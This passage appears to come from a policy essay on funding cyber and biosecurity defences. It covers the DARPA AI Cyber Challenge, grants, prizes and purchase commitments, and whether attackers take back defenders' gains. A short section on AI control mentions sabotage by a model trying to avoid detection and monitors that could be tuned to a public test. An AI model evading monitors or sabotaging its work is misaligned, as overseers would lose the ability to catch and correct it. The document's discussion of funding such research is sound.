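Most of the *OSS-CRS* team are at Georgia Tech, where Team Atlanta is based, and they were proposing a remedy, so they had some reason to emphasise the problem. Their comparison lists exceptions: Trail of Bits had released a version of its system, Buttercup, that runs on a laptop, and two other teams had also made standalone versions.

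Still, the problem follows from the rules. Teams had to open-source their code, but they earned nothing for making it something a stranger could install and use. With $135,000 each to spend, they also had little reason to economise. Zhang and colleagues suggest that future contests add a track with small budgets and plan for adoption with open-source projects from the start.

The remedy, OSS-CRS, is a framework that runs cyber reasoning systems on a single machine, limits what each can spend and lets them exchange findings. It works with more than 1,000 projects that already use OSS-Fuzz, Google's free fuzzing service. Moving three of Atlantis's flaw-finding components to it took a total of about eight person-days. The team then ran the result on eight projects for up to a day each, with at most $50 of AI model use per project, and found ten new bugs. When the team wrote the paper, maintainers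 had fixed three and confirmed one, but had not yet responded about the other six.

Eight person-days is very little compared with two years of development, although people less familiar with Atlantis would have needed longer. A modest prize for the first system an outsider could install and run might have made this step happen months earlier.

### Fixes after the contest

DARPA set aside a separate $1.4 million to reward finalists who later found and fixed flaws in important real-world software. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the teams had found 83 flaws in more than 30 projects by the time the programme ended in March 2026, including some in Android and Linux. DARPA awarded $830,000, or $10,000 per flaw, and left 41% of the money unspent.

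Operators of critical infrastructure were harder to reach than open-source maintainers. Nighswander told Cybersecurity Dive that Theori had signed agreements with "fewer than five" of them. Some operators didn't understand how the systems would fit into their networks, some thought their own security staff were enough, and others were interested but couldn't get permission. In the most successful partnership, Trail of Bits and the US health department looked for flaws in medical devices. Trail of Bits had to build an entirely new system for this, because the software in such devices usually comes without source code.

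The teams also had to learn how to approach maintainers. Some projects thought it too aggressive for a stranger to begin by submitting an AI-written patch. Members of an OpenSSF group for the teams suggested first reporting the problem, explaining how the system found it, and attaching the patch for the maintainers to consider.

OpenSSF took on OSS-CRS as a project in April, as Diecks (2026) announced in *From AIxCC to OpenSSF*, and now also hosts FuzzingBrain, the system from All You Need Is a Fuzzing Brain. Woeste gives these later results:

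| Team or system | Flaws found | Confirmed by maintainers | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| FuzzingBrain | 62 in 26 projects | 43 | 36 |
| Team Atlanta, using OSS-CRS | 25 in 16 projects | 17 | 9 |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 22, including 12 related to the Linux kernel | not given | not given |

Maintainers had fixed more than half of FuzzingBrain's findings, compared with roughly one in eight of the reports Anthropic sent to open-source projects. This suggests that maintainers can keep up with a few dozen checked reports spread over many projects. It doesn't show that the teams' systems were better than Anthropic's, because the teams chose their projects and sent far fewer reports.

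### The price of a fix

The main prizes and later awards total about $30.3 million, or roughly $670,000 for each of the 45 confirmed fixes in Woeste's figures. If maintainers eventually fixed all 136 issues that Woeste lists, including the 27 from the contest, the cost would still be about $220,000 per fix. By comparison, curl's bug bounty cost a little over $1,000 per confirmed flaw.

This makes the contest look worse than it was. The 45 fixes leave out those from the medical-device project, from Theori's commercial work and from teams that published no count. More importantly, the prize money paid for reusable systems. The whole cost of development is counted against the first few dozen fixes, while the next one may cost a few hundred or a few thousand dollars. The average cost per fix will keep falling for as long as people use the systems.

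In other ways, the figure makes the contest look better than it was. It leaves out DARPA's cost of running the contest, the donated computing and AI model credits, and the work of more than 100 organisations that helped. It also leaves out the time of the 35 teams that didn't reach the final, and of the engineers and maintainers who checked the findings. It counts every fix as a result of the contest, although maintainers or other AI tools would have found some of the same flaws anyway. A fix in an open-source project also protects users only once they install it.

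The average also doesn't account for how serious each flaw is. A Linux fix that prevents a shutdown of hospital equipment could be worth far more than $670,000, while a fix for a harmless crash could be worth almost nothing.

### What better AI models would have delivered anyway

The best evidence comes from the winners, Team Atlanta, whose *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* (February 2026) tested ten combinations of commercial coding agents and AI models on the 63 planted flaws, using default settings. The best combination correctly patched about 45, and the weakest about 36. In the earlier test with a model that was available during the contest, a coding agent had patched 33. So within six months of the final, a single tool that anyone could rent patched slightly more of these flaws than the seven specialised systems had combined.

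The comparison favours the coding agents. Team Atlanta gave each one an input that triggered the flaw and a record of the crash, whereas the contest systems had to find the flaw first while handling many other challenges at once. But finding flaws also improved quickly without a prize. In November 2026, OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* described a single run in which one of its models confirmed and wrote patches for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, each of which could give an ordinary user full control of the computer. The run cost $1.2 million, or about $1,280 per flaw (Kovacs, 2026, *AI Agents Got Root on Linux via 948 Kernel Flaws*). That is less than the $2,100 per patch that Trail of Bits' system spent in the final, although the tasks were different and OpenAI's model is not public.

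AI companies had commercial reasons to make their models better at programming, so most of this progress would probably have happened without DARPA. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all donated model credits and technical support to the contest, which may have drawn their attention to patching, but nobody has measured this. The contest seems to have been about six months ahead of general-purpose tools in patching alone, but it lost that lead during the seven months when outsiders struggled to run most of the systems.

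Better models still produce patches that look right but are wrong. In Team Atlanta's test, between 20% and 40% of the patches that passed every automated check were wrong. Some stopped the crash but left its cause in place, and others changed what the program did. Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet, in *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, tested two newer models on six difficult real flaws and found that they rarely produced a complete patch without side effects.

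Work from the contest could still help here. Its most accurate systems tested each patch against several proofs, fuzzed the patched program or had a model criticise the result. Trail of Bits and Team Atlanta got 16–21% of their submitted patches wrong, compared with 38% for the coding agent of the time. Team Atlanta has since found that having a model choose among patches from three different agents usually works at least as well as using the best single agent. It built this method into OSS-CRS, where anyone can use it with the best models available.

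## What can grants and purchase commitments do that prizes cannot?

Grants are push funding, designed to support teams while they work. DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge also did this, although DARPA called it a prize competition. It paid about 70% of the main prize money before the final, so small teams had money to live on while they built their systems. A purchase commitment is pull funding, like a pure prize, but it pays for each usable item delivered. For example, a buyer might commit to a million masks at a set price and standard. Britain has made a purchase commitment for AI hardware that includes £150 million promised in advance for novel chips, according to the UK government's *A decisive shift to power British AI*.

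### Who bears the risk of failure

Suppose each attempt to build a defensive tool costs $1 million and has a one-in-four chance of working. A funder that gives four teams $1 million each has a 68% chance of getting at least one working tool.

If the funder offers a single prize instead, and picks the winner at random when several teams succeed, each team has about a 17% chance of winning. The prize has to be about $5.9 million for a team to break even on average. The funder then has a 68% chance of paying $5.9 million and otherwise pays nothing, which again averages $4 million.

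A prize saves the funder money only if teams overestimate their chances of winning or want something besides the cash, such as publicity. Otherwise it just moves the risk from the funder to the teams. A large company can absorb a $1 million loss, but two researchers with a good idea usually can't, so they won't enter.

A prize also requires the funder to know in advance what counts as success, and teams tend to neglect whatever the rules leave out. The AI Cyber Challenge gave no points for making systems that outsiders could run, and most of the systems were hard to run. A purchase commitment requires even more foresight, because the funder has to set a standard, a price and a quantity.

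A grant-maker only has to judge whether the people and their plan are promising. But a team with a grant loses little if its work turns out to be useless, and reviewers may favour people they already know.

### Which kind of funding suits which defence

A prize suits a software tool that the funder can test cheaply, for example by planting flaws in a program and counting correct patches. But the tool will need updates for as long as people use it, which is long after the contest ends. The funder could add a purchase commitment, promising perhaps $5,000 for each water utility that installs the tool and still runs it a year later. The developers would then have a reason to make it easy to install, and the funder would owe nothing if no utility wanted it.

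Outbreak detection is a public good, so no single person or company has much reason to pay for it. *Public Data for Health* (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026) makes a similar argument about scientific datasets. The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI, is supporting such datasets with more than $125 million.

A prize for detecting the next new pathogen would be a bad way to pay for a surveillance network. If the network costs $37 million a year, as in the earlier 100-site example, and a new pathogen appears every 20 years on average, the prize would have to be at least $740 million to cover this. The operator would have to borrow for decades without knowing when it would be paid. A yearly contract works better, and the funder could still tie part of the payment to results by secretly adding harmless genetic material to some samples and checking how quickly the operator reports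 it.

AI control has no agreed measure of success. A prize for the monitor that catches the most sabotage on a public test would lead teams to tune their monitors to that test, and nobody knows how closely the sabotage in the test resembles that of a model that is really trying to avoid detection. Grants let researchers pursue several definitions of success.

Grants can also pay for research to develop the missing measures. In biosecurity, the Hewlett Foundation gave researchers $3.4 million to study how AI models' benchmark scores relate to real laboratory capabilities, according to the UVA School of Data Science's *Hewlett Foundation Awards $3.4M to Study AI and Biosecurity Risks* (2026). A reliable measure would let later funders pay for safeguards shown to reduce the risk.

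### Money for cybersecurity

OpenAI started its cybersecurity grant programme in 2023 with $1 million. It awards grants in increments of $10,000, as cash, credits for its models or similar support. The programme excludes offensive projects and favours work that applicants plan to share widely. Early recipients included a laboratory at the University of California, Berkeley, that works on stopping attackers from hijacking AI models with hidden instructions, and Coguard, a company that uses AI to find incorrectly configured software.

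The company's current programme is a thousand times larger. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) promises $1 billion in subsidised access to its cybersecurity models, with training and technical support, mainly for organisations with few resources, such as water utilities, local governments, community banks and open-source maintainers. OpenAI wants them to use the subsidy within six months of the programme's September launch.

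The Next Web's *OpenAI puts $1bn behind cyber defence for water utilities and community banks* points out that none of the $1bn is cash. If the whole sum were split equally among the United States' roughly 50,000 community water systems, each would get $20,000 of access and support. That could help a utility find flaws and test fixes, but the utility would still have to pay staff to install the fixes and keep the water running meanwhile.

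HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announces £60 million for a National Cyber Shield, of which £25 million is a challenge fund for companies working on AI and cybersecurity. Another £70 million will pay for a centre that uses AI to find vulnerabilities in critical infrastructure. Since defenders already find flaws much faster than they fix them, the centre's value will depend on whether infrastructure operators can act on what it finds.

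The Foresight Institute, a non-profit that supports emerging technologies, makes smaller grants for computer security and other work on AI, with monthly deadlines. The institute's *Secure AI* also advertises the $10,000 Norm Hardy Prize for usable security, which it describes as "making the secure way the easy way". The prize addresses the adoption gap directly, since people often bypass protections that slow them down.

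### Money for biosecurity

The Cabinet Office's *Biosecurity Frontiers* (2026) offers up to £2 million for detecting outbreaks, using AI to develop tests, drugs and vaccines, and improving protective equipment. The government expects to make five to seven awards of about £100,000 to £500,000 each. Possible projects include masks that fit more people and air monitors for busy public places. Although the government calls the scheme a competition, the awards pay for proposed work, as grants do.

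The projects can last at most 12 months, and most will end before their technology is ready for everyday use. The government rates technology readiness on a nine-step scale, where step nine is a proven system in operation. Projects on detection and protective equipment must finish between step four, a laboratory test, and step six, a demonstration in realistic conditions. Applicants must outline what they would do next, but the competition doesn't fund that work.

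Choosing the projects also takes time. The competition opened in April and the government planned to start contracts in September, so even on schedule, teams would wait about five months to begin a project of a year or less. That is a long delay in a field that AI is changing quickly.

In October, the government announced a much larger project, an AI Biosecurity Lab that will begin with early detection and faster vaccines and treatments. The lab will receive £100 million of public money and up to £200 million in model credits, access and support from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026). Stan (2026) notes in *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic* that the announcement gave no start date for the lab and no timeframe for the government's spending.

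Zaremba's *Resilience in the age of AI* (2026) says the OpenAI Foundation was finalising more than $130 million in grants for what it calls AI resilience. Its plans cover biosecurity, cybersecurity, the safety of AI models and AI's effects on young people. In biosecurity, the foundation will prioritise defences that work against any pathogen, such as protective equipment and cleaner indoor air. OpenAI itself has also made smaller grants in this field. Scientific American's *OpenAI funds research to try to stop AI from being used* reports that OpenAI chose the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit, as one of 14 grantees from more than 400 applicants. The grant pays for an international system for sharing information about AI-related biological threats.

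Two other philanthropic funders support work that has few paying customers. Coefficient Giving (Open Philanthropy until November 2025) has funded the Nucleic Acid Observatory, a project that looks for unknown pathogens in wastewater. Sentinel Bio, which works to prevent catastrophic pandemics, has supported IBBIS, an organisation in Geneva that offers free software for screening DNA orders.

### Money for AI control

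The largest public programme in this area is the Alignment Project, led by the UK AI Security Institute. The institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* puts the project's total funding at £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. The institute received more than 800 applications, shortlisted 101 and funded 60. If it spends the full £27 million on those 60, the average grant will be about £450,000.

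The projects show that researchers are far from agreeing on a single measure. LawZero, a non-profit founded by the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, is developing a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. A group led by the economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris is studying which rules and incentives would keep AI systems under control. Prize judges could hardly use the same test for LawZero's system and a study of rules and incentives.

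Grant programmes can also stop abruptly. The AI Security Institute first said it would open another round in the summer of 2026, but now says in *The Alignment Project* that a similar programme that year is unlikely. It still expects to offer other academic grants, and the Treasury has promised it another £120 million for testing and research. A gap between rounds matters more for a research group than for a weekend hackathon team, because the group has to pay salaries in the meantime.

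The institute has two smaller schemes. Its Systemic Safety Grants aim to protect infrastructure and public services that use AI, and had £8.5 million earmarked, according to Computer Weekly's *UK government unveils AI safety research funding details*. Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research* reports that its Challenge Fund has £5 million for AI security research. Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, planned to spend about $40 million on a 2025 call for technical AI safety research.

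The research firm Gartner forecast in July 2025 that the world would spend about $240 billion on cybersecurity in 2026. The programmes for defence are tiny in comparison:

| Programme | Sum | What it pays for |
|---|---|---|
| Norm Hardy Prize | $10,000 | Usable security |
| Def/acc hackathon, 2025 | Over $20,000 | Prizes for weekend prototypes |
| OpenAI's first cybersecurity grants | $1 million | Tools and research |
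| Biosecurity Frontiers | Up to £2 million | Projects of up to 12 months |
| AI Security Institute Challenge Fund | £5 million | AI security research |
| Systemic Safety Grants | £8.5 million | Protecting systems that use AI |
| National Cyber Shield challenge fund | £25 million | AI and cybersecurity companies |
| Alignment Project | £27 million | 60 research projects |
| AI Cyber Challenge | $29.5 million | Main prizes over two years |
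| Coefficient Giving's 2025 call | About $40 million | Technical AI safety research |
| AI Biosecurity Lab | £100 million, plus up to £200 million in credits and support | Detection, vaccines and treatments |
| OpenAI Foundation, AI resilience | Over $130 million | Grants in four areas |
| Daybreak for Frontline Defenders | $1 billion | Model access, training and support |
| World cybersecurity spending, 2026 | About $240 billion | Products and services |

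The world spends about $240 billion a year on cybersecurity, while DARPA offered about $30 million in main prizes over two years. A programme of that size can't protect many organisations by paying for their security, but if it made global spending 0.1% more effective, the benefit would be worth $240 million a year. Funders can therefore achieve the most by supporting tools and methods that many other organisations will adopt.

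### What research grants cause

The best evidence on early-stage grants comes from *Financing Innovation* (Howell, 2017), which studied US Department of Energy grants to small firms. A grant's effect is hard to measure because strong applicants might have succeeded without one. Howell therefore used officials' rankings of the applicants in each competition to compare firms just above the funding cutoff with those just below it. The two groups were much alike, so later differences between them were probably due to the grant.

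A first grant of about $150,000 raised a firm's chance of later receiving venture capital from 10% to 19%. It also increased patenting and revenue, with larger effects for firms that had more trouble raising money. At that rate, a funder would have to make about 11 grants, costing around $1.7 million, for one additional firm to receive venture capital. Larger second-stage grants of about $1 million did little to attract more venture capital. Howell concludes that the first grant helped mainly by paying for a prototype, which let firms show investors that the technology worked.

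This is encouraging for small grants to security companies, which need prototypes and have customers to sell to. It applies less well to a free tool for open-source maintainers or to a wastewater network. A prototype can show that such a defence works, but investors will stay away if nobody will pay for it. Venture capital is also a poor measure of safety, since investors can make money from a security product that stops few attacks.

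*Opening up Military Innovation* (Howell, Rathje, Van Reenen and Wong, 2021) suggests that funders shouldn't specify the technology too narrowly. It compared two kinds of US Air Force competition for small firms. The Air Force described the technology it wanted in conventional competitions, and let firms propose whatever they thought it needed in open ones. Winning an open competition made firms more likely to attract venture capital and later military contracts, while winning a conventional one had little effect on either. The open competitions also attracted younger firms with less military experience, which may explain part of the difference.

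The AI Security Institute could study its own grants in a similar way. The *AISI Challenge Fund* asks applicants for research that would not happen without the money, but applicants have an obvious reason to claim that. The Alignment Project shortlisted 41 proposals that it didn't fund. In two years, the institute could check how many of those projects went ahead anyway and compare those that narrowly missed funding with those that narrowly got it. With so few projects, it could detect only a large effect, such as a rise from 40% completed to 80%. Detecting an effect as small as Howell's would take several rounds of data.

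### What prizes cause

*Inducement Prizes and Innovation* (Brunt, Lerner and Nicholas, 2012) studies the farm-machinery prizes that the Royal Agricultural Society of England offered between 1839 and 1939. Inventors submitted about 15,000 entries, and the society gave about 2,000 awards. The paper compares the prizes offered each year with the number of entries and with patents for the same kinds of machinery.

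Funders often offer prizes in fields that are already advancing, which makes the prizes look more effective than they are. For part of the period, the society avoided this by rotating the categories on a fixed schedule, so it offered a prize for ploughs whether or not ploughs were improving. Prizes attracted many more entries and raised the quality of patents, and the effect on patents was clearest under the rotation. Brunt and colleagues also found that inventors were not simply moving from one kind of machine to another.

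In contests for farm machinery, medals mattered more than prize money because farmers used them to decide which machines to buy, and a manufacturer could earn far more from sales than from the prize itself. A prize for a defensive tool could work the same way if hospitals or utilities trusted the judges. But farmers could see whether a plough worked, whereas a hospital that isn't attacked can't tell whether its new tool helped. The organiser of a security prize would have to keep testing the winners against new attacks, because a tool that deserved a medal last year may be easy to evade now.

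### What purchase commitments cause

In 2007, five governments and the Gates Foundation promised $1.5 billion for vaccines against pneumococcus, a bacterium that causes pneumonia and meningitis. A vaccine already existed, but it was expensive and didn't cover some strains common in poor countries. Manufacturers had little reason to build factories for customers who couldn't pay much. They also feared that buyers would force the price down once the factories were finished.

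Under the advance market commitment, a manufacturer agreed to supply a set number of doses each year for ten years at no more than $3.50 each. Donors added another $3.50 per dose for roughly the first fifth. A company that promised 30 million doses a year could earn about $225 million extra, enough to help pay for a factory, but only if poor countries ordered the vaccine. If they didn't, the donors would keep most of their money.

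In *Advance Market Commitments* (2020), Kremer, Levin and Snyder report that three pneumococcal vaccines qualified for a purchase commitment and that more than 150 million children were immunised, saving an estimated 700,000 lives. To estimate the commitment's effect, they compared uptake with that of the rotavirus vaccine, which had no such commitment, and found that pneumococcal vaccine use in poor countries caught up with the world average about five years sooner.

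This is weaker evidence than Howell's, because the two vaccines differed in other ways and Kremer had helped to design the scheme. Companies were also close to finishing two of the vaccines when the donors made their promise. The case is therefore better evidence about getting a known product to people than about inventing a new one. A similar commitment could still be useful for respirators and air filters, which already exist but too few people have.

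Pneumococcus was killing children every year, so countries knew roughly how many doses they needed. A defence against an attack that may never happen gets no orders unless a government decides to stockpile it. The United States tried this with Project BioShield. In 2004 Congress set aside $5.6 billion for the project to buy, over ten years, drugs and vaccines against biological and other unconventional weapons. In its first large contract, the government agreed to pay the small company VaxGen $877.5 million, on delivery, for 75 million doses of an anthrax vaccine.

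VaxGen ran into problems with the vaccine and missed a deadline to begin a trial, so the government cancelled the contract in 2006. Taxpayers had lost little money, but they had no new vaccine after two years. That month, Congress created an agency, BARDA, that could also pay companies during development. BioShield shows that a government can buy protection against an attack that hasn't happened, but a small company may not survive until it is paid.

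### Combining grants and purchases

Operation Warp Speed, the US programme for Covid vaccines, used both development funding and purchase commitments. The government paid Moderna, which had never brought a product to market, nearly $1 billion to develop and test its vaccine, then agreed to pay about $1.5 billion for the first 100 million doses. Pfizer could afford to take the risk itself and accepted no US development money, only a promise of $1.95 billion for 100 million doses if its vaccine succeeded. American regulators authorised the two vaccines a week apart in December 2020.

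The government also backed six main vaccines and paid for manufacturing before the trials had finished. Three of the six had US authorisation by the end of February 2021. If each of six vaccines has an independent 40% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 95%. The failures cost billions, but a month's delay would have cost far more. Nobody can say exactly how much time the programme saved, because we can't observe what would have happened without it.

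Warp Speed is a good model for responding to an attack but a poor one for preparing years ahead. Covid was spreading so widely that Pfizer's trial of more than 43,000 people recorded 170 cases within months, eight of them among people who had received the vaccine. This meant the government could pay for a result that everyone could check. No such trial can show whether a vaccine works against a pathogen that nobody has caught. Researchers can test such a vaccine on animals and measure people's immune responses, but the government would have to decide how much of that evidence justifies a purchase.

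Governments also find it easier to fund defences during an emergency than in the years between emergencies. If an engineered pandemic has a 1% chance of happening each year and would cost $10 trillion, a defence that halves the damage is worth up to $50 billion a year. Yet a government that pays for it for ten years will have about a 90% chance of seeing no pandemic, and the next government may decide to save the money. A long contract would protect the programme from this, as ten-year supply agreements did for pneumococcal vaccines. Regular drills and tests would show whether the defence still worked before an attack came, so the government could cancel the contract if it did not.

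## Does money spent on defence stay with defenders, or do attackers take the gain back?

A funder can pay for a defence that works without shifting the balance towards defenders. Defenders may never install it, and attackers may use it themselves, change their methods or choose other victims. Some defences could also alarm a rival state and make conflict more likely.

### Tools that help both sides

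Corsi and colleagues argue that most advanced AI systems don't inherently favour attack or defence. Which side gains depends on who can get a system, how easily they can modify it and how its makers release it. A grant for a better tool for finding software flaws may therefore help criminals as much as it helps hospitals.

In May 2026, Google reported the first confirmed case of criminals using AI to develop a working exploit for a flaw unknown to the software's makers. The exploit bypassed the second login step in a popular administration tool, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). The group planned to use it on a large scale, but its own mistakes probably interfered.

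The cost of finding flaws is also falling fast. In *The falling cost of a hack*, the security company Xint tested public AI models on one critical flaw in V8, the part of Chrome that runs websites' code. An early attempt took 25 hours and $350 and failed. One model found the flaw for $43 in July, and another found it for about $4 in September. The test covered only one flaw, and Xint sells AI security testing, but $4 would deter very few attackers.

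Even a flaw that defenders find first can help attackers once it becomes public. An AI research agent found a serious flaw in software from BeyondTrust, which disclosed it in February. Greig (2026), in *Google*, reports that one group of attackers was exploiting it within four days and five more groups within a week. Google's researchers think attackers may now use AI mainly to turn patches and announcements into exploits, which takes less effort than finding new flaws.

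Defenders can respond by getting the tool before attackers do, as in Project Glasswing. Moulange complains that this rarely happens in biology, where many people working on pandemic preparedness had received no special access from any major AI company. Early access also doesn't make users install fixes sooner, so a BeyondTrust customer that took a week to update was exposed no matter how early the agent had found the flaw.

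Funders can also choose defences that attackers can't use, such as air filters, offline backups and methods for tracing a pathogen. To identify them in advance, Moulange recommends two questions from Jason Matheny, the head of RAND: how long would a rival power need to turn the technology into a weapon after learning of it, and how long would a terrorist group need with the resources al-Qaeda had in the early 2000s? Neither is ever likely to make a weapon from an air filter, but the time could be much shorter for a tool that designs proteins.

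A dual-use tool can still be worth funding if attackers already have something similar. If anyone can find a serious browser flaw for $4, a subsidised scanner could help a water utility a great deal while giving criminals almost nothing new. The danger is greatest when a project gives attackers a new ability, or gives them one much sooner than they would otherwise have had it.

### Attackers who adapt or choose other victims

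As email filters improved, attackers started phoning people instead. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports that only 6% of the intrusions investigated by Google's security firm Mandiant in 2025 began with fraudulent emails, while 11% began with fraudulent phone calls. A company with good backups can refuse to pay a ransom, so ransomware gangs now try to destroy the backups as well.

Defenders nevertheless kept some of what they had gained. CyberScoop's *Attackers hit vulnerabilities hard last year*, which summarises Verizon's annual breach study, reports that 69% of ransomware victims said they didn't pay, and that the median payment fell from $150,000 to almost $140,000. Healey and Jain (2025), in *Are Cyber Defenders Winning?*, cite an estimate that ransomware gangs' total revenue fell by 35% in 2024, even though the number of victims was at or near a record. Phoning people also takes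 attackers more time than emailing them, at least until AI can make convincing calls cheaply.

Attackers may also move to weaker targets. Suppose a gang breaks into ten of a country's 100 hospitals each year, and a grant makes 20 of the 100 impossible to break into. If the gang can tell which hospitals are protected, it attacks ten of the other 80. The number of victims stays at ten, and each unprotected hospital's risk rises from 10% to 12.5%. If the gang can't tell, a fifth of its attempts fail and the number of victims falls to eight. So a funder that can protect only some hospitals should avoid publishing a list of the protected ones.

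Healey and Jain report that since 2008, the chance of an incident has fallen by a third for companies with revenue above $1 billion and doubled for small businesses. Attackers moving from large companies to small ones may explain some of the increase for small businesses, but cheaper attacks and new ways of collecting ransoms probably explain more. The total number of reported incidents per quarter grew to 6.5 times its earlier level, and attackers who only changed targets would have left the total unchanged. There are also far fewer large companies than small ones, so attacks diverted from them could hardly double the risk for everyone else.

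AI could make displacement less important by letting attackers hit everyone at once. *The Exploit Was the Bottleneck* (Ezra and Zhang, 2026), an article for the investment firm a16z, describes a campaign that began in late August. One person directed a few hundred AI agents, running on a cheap open model, against software that manages printers. The agents broke into 395 organisations in 48 countries, and half of those organisations were schools. When an attack needed a skilled person's time, small organisations used to escape because they weren't worth the effort. If agents attack every vulnerable school anyway, protecting one doesn't push the attack onto another.

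The best response to both kinds of adaptation is to protect everyone at once. Healey (2021), in *Understanding the Offense's Systemwide Advantage in Cyberspace*, points out that attackers can reach many victims with one success. A single intrusion at the software company SolarWinds directly affected 18,000 companies. Defenders can't keep up by spending a dollar to stop a dollar's worth of attack, so each dollar has to stop hundreds or thousands of attacks. Healey's examples of defences on this scale include Windows Update, which sends patches to users' computers, and end-to-end encryption. Healey also recommends listing the components in each software product, so that users can quickly find out whether a newly discovered flaw affects them.

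Modest protection for everyone can prevent more harm than strong protection for a few. Suppose each hospital has a 10% chance of a successful attack each year. If a funder spent $10 million on upgrades that stop 90% of these attacks at 100 hospitals, it would prevent nine a year. If it spent the same money turning on a default setting that stops only 10% of attacks at 5,000 hospitals, it would prevent 50.

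Slayton compares one attacker with one defender, while Healey considers all the attackers and defenders on the internet. Healey warns against drawing broad conclusions from Stuxnet because it was much more sophisticated than ordinary mass attacks. Robbing thousands of small businesses can be cheap even if sabotaging a centrifuge is expensive.

Defences on this scale also have limits. A software update can protect every user at once, but it can also spread an attack to all of them, and SolarWinds' attackers used one to reach its customers. Other defences protect only people who buy new equipment. The iPhone 17's built-in protection against memory errors requires no effort from its owners but doesn't help people with older phones. Readers of Schneier's *Apple’s Bug Bounty Program* (2025) quoted Apple's promise to give a thousand of the new phones to civil society groups for people at risk from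 spyware.

Healey forecasts in *Driven by AI, the Future of Cybersecurity Will Resemble the Past* (2026) that AI defences will at first mainly help organisations with large security budgets, which are a small minority, and customers of the big AI companies and platforms. Factory equipment, medical devices and home routers mostly fall outside that protection.

### Defences that nobody installs

In March 2017, Microsoft patched a serious flaw in Windows. A month later, someone leaked a US National Security Agency exploit for it. The WannaCry attack used the exploit 59 days after the patch came out and disrupted 81 of England's 236 hospital trusts, according to Ezra and Zhang. The patch was free, but many hospitals hadn't installed it.

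Organisations have recently become slower at patching. Verizon studied how more than 13,000 of them dealt with flaws that the US government lists as known to be exploited. CyberScoop reports that they fully fixed 26% of these flaws in 2025, down from 38% a year earlier, and that the median time for a full fix rose from 32 to 43 days.

The median number of listed flaws an organisation had to fix also rose, from 11 to 16. Organisations seem to have fixed about as many as before, since 38% of 11 and 26% of 16 are both about four. This is a rough check, because it multiplies a median by an overall percentage. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) notes that Verizon's data predate the surge in AI-assisted flaw-finding, so AI can't be the main reason for the backlog.

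Murphy and Stone call the organisations most at risk "trailing-edge". These organisations rely on old software and have too few security staff. A well-equipped company might use AI to verify all its code, but that would do little for a business that can't keep up with ordinary updates.

Moulange divides defensive acceleration into three steps:

1. Choose a field that matters strategically, and identify technologies in it that probably favour defenders.
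2. Develop them before, faster or further than technologies that favour attackers or help both sides equally.
3. Plan in advance how to get each technology to defenders, and carry out the plan once it is ready.

Moulange thinks people most neglect the last step, which is getting defenders to use a tool. Researchers often announce that a tool will speed up vaccine development and then put the code online. They may not have asked vaccine developers whether they need it, checked that it works better than what they already use, or told them it exists. A laboratory that tries the tool may lose a month to poor instructions. The AI Cyber Challenge had the same weakness, because teams earned nothing for making their working systems usable by outsiders.

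Moulange expects companies to do better than academics at this, because customers pay only for something useful. But some of the people who most need a defence can't pay much for it. GlaxoSmithKline spent 24 years developing a tuberculosis vaccine, then essentially shelved it in favour of a shingles vaccine that used the same technology. Where no market exists, Moulange wants funders to confirm that defenders want the tool, give them early versions and measure how much it helps.

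Moulange calls for randomised trials to measure defensive uplift. Researchers already test how much AI helps beginners in the laboratory, and they could do the same for expert defenders. Suppose analysts normally recognise an engineered sequence within a day in 50% of cases. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 70%, a trial would need about 90 analysts with an AI tool and 90 without. That many specialists may not be available, but each could work on several cases, some with the tool and some without.

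Such a trial shows what a tool does for people who use it, but not how many will. To measure both, a funder could offer the tool to a random half of 400 hospitals and compare the two halves a year later, keeping hospitals that turned it down in the group that was offered it. If the tool cuts patching time by 20 days but a quarter of those hospitals adopt it, the average improvement across the group is five days. The five-day figure is the one to use in judging whether the programme has shifted the balance. If a phone call to each hospital doubled adoption, it would help as much as doubling the tool's effect.

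### Defences that alarm a rival

The 2026 essay that introduced the flat country and its mountainous neighbour also warns of a "cult of the defensive". The phrase plays on the "cult of the offensive", the belief before 1914 that a quick attack would win the next war. The essay claims that people now make the opposite mistake by expecting new technology to make attacks so difficult that little else matters, and by neglecting the alliances and institutions that keep the peace.

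The essay's precedent is missile defence, which can make a nuclear standoff more dangerous. Suppose two rivals have 1,000 nuclear missiles each, and one side builds interceptors that can stop 100. In a full attack against that side, 900 missiles would still get through. But if that side struck first and destroyed 900 of its rival's missiles on the ground, the interceptors could stop the remaining 100. The rival therefore has reason to build more missiles or prepare to launch sooner. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit such defences in 1972, partly because of this problem.

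Some biological defences could cause similar alarm. A state that secretly vaccinated its soldiers against a rare pathogen would have less to fear from releasing it, so a rival that found out might suspect the state was planning an attack. Publishing the vaccine's design and offering doses to other countries would remove the advantage and help reassure the rival. A funder can ask whether a defence would also protect rivals, and whether it would make striking first safer. Cleaner air in schools raises much less concern than a secret vaccine.

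In cybersecurity, defenders can come to depend on whoever supplies their defences. Healey (2026) expects few states to welcome relying on a handful of American or Chinese companies for protection. This year the US government briefly shut down two of Anthropic's models, which suggests that foreign customers could quickly lose their defences in a dispute.

The destabilisation argument is much weaker for criminals and lone attackers, because a hospital's software updates or air filters don't threaten them. The essay accepts this for lone bioterrorists and considers some defensive acceleration very promising, especially in biology. Its claim that technology is crowding out diplomacy is a judgement, and it gives no figures for spending on either. Some technologies also help diplomacy. For example, reliable evidence of where a pathogen came from could help diplomats persuade other governments to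 act.

### Signs of a shift in cybersecurity

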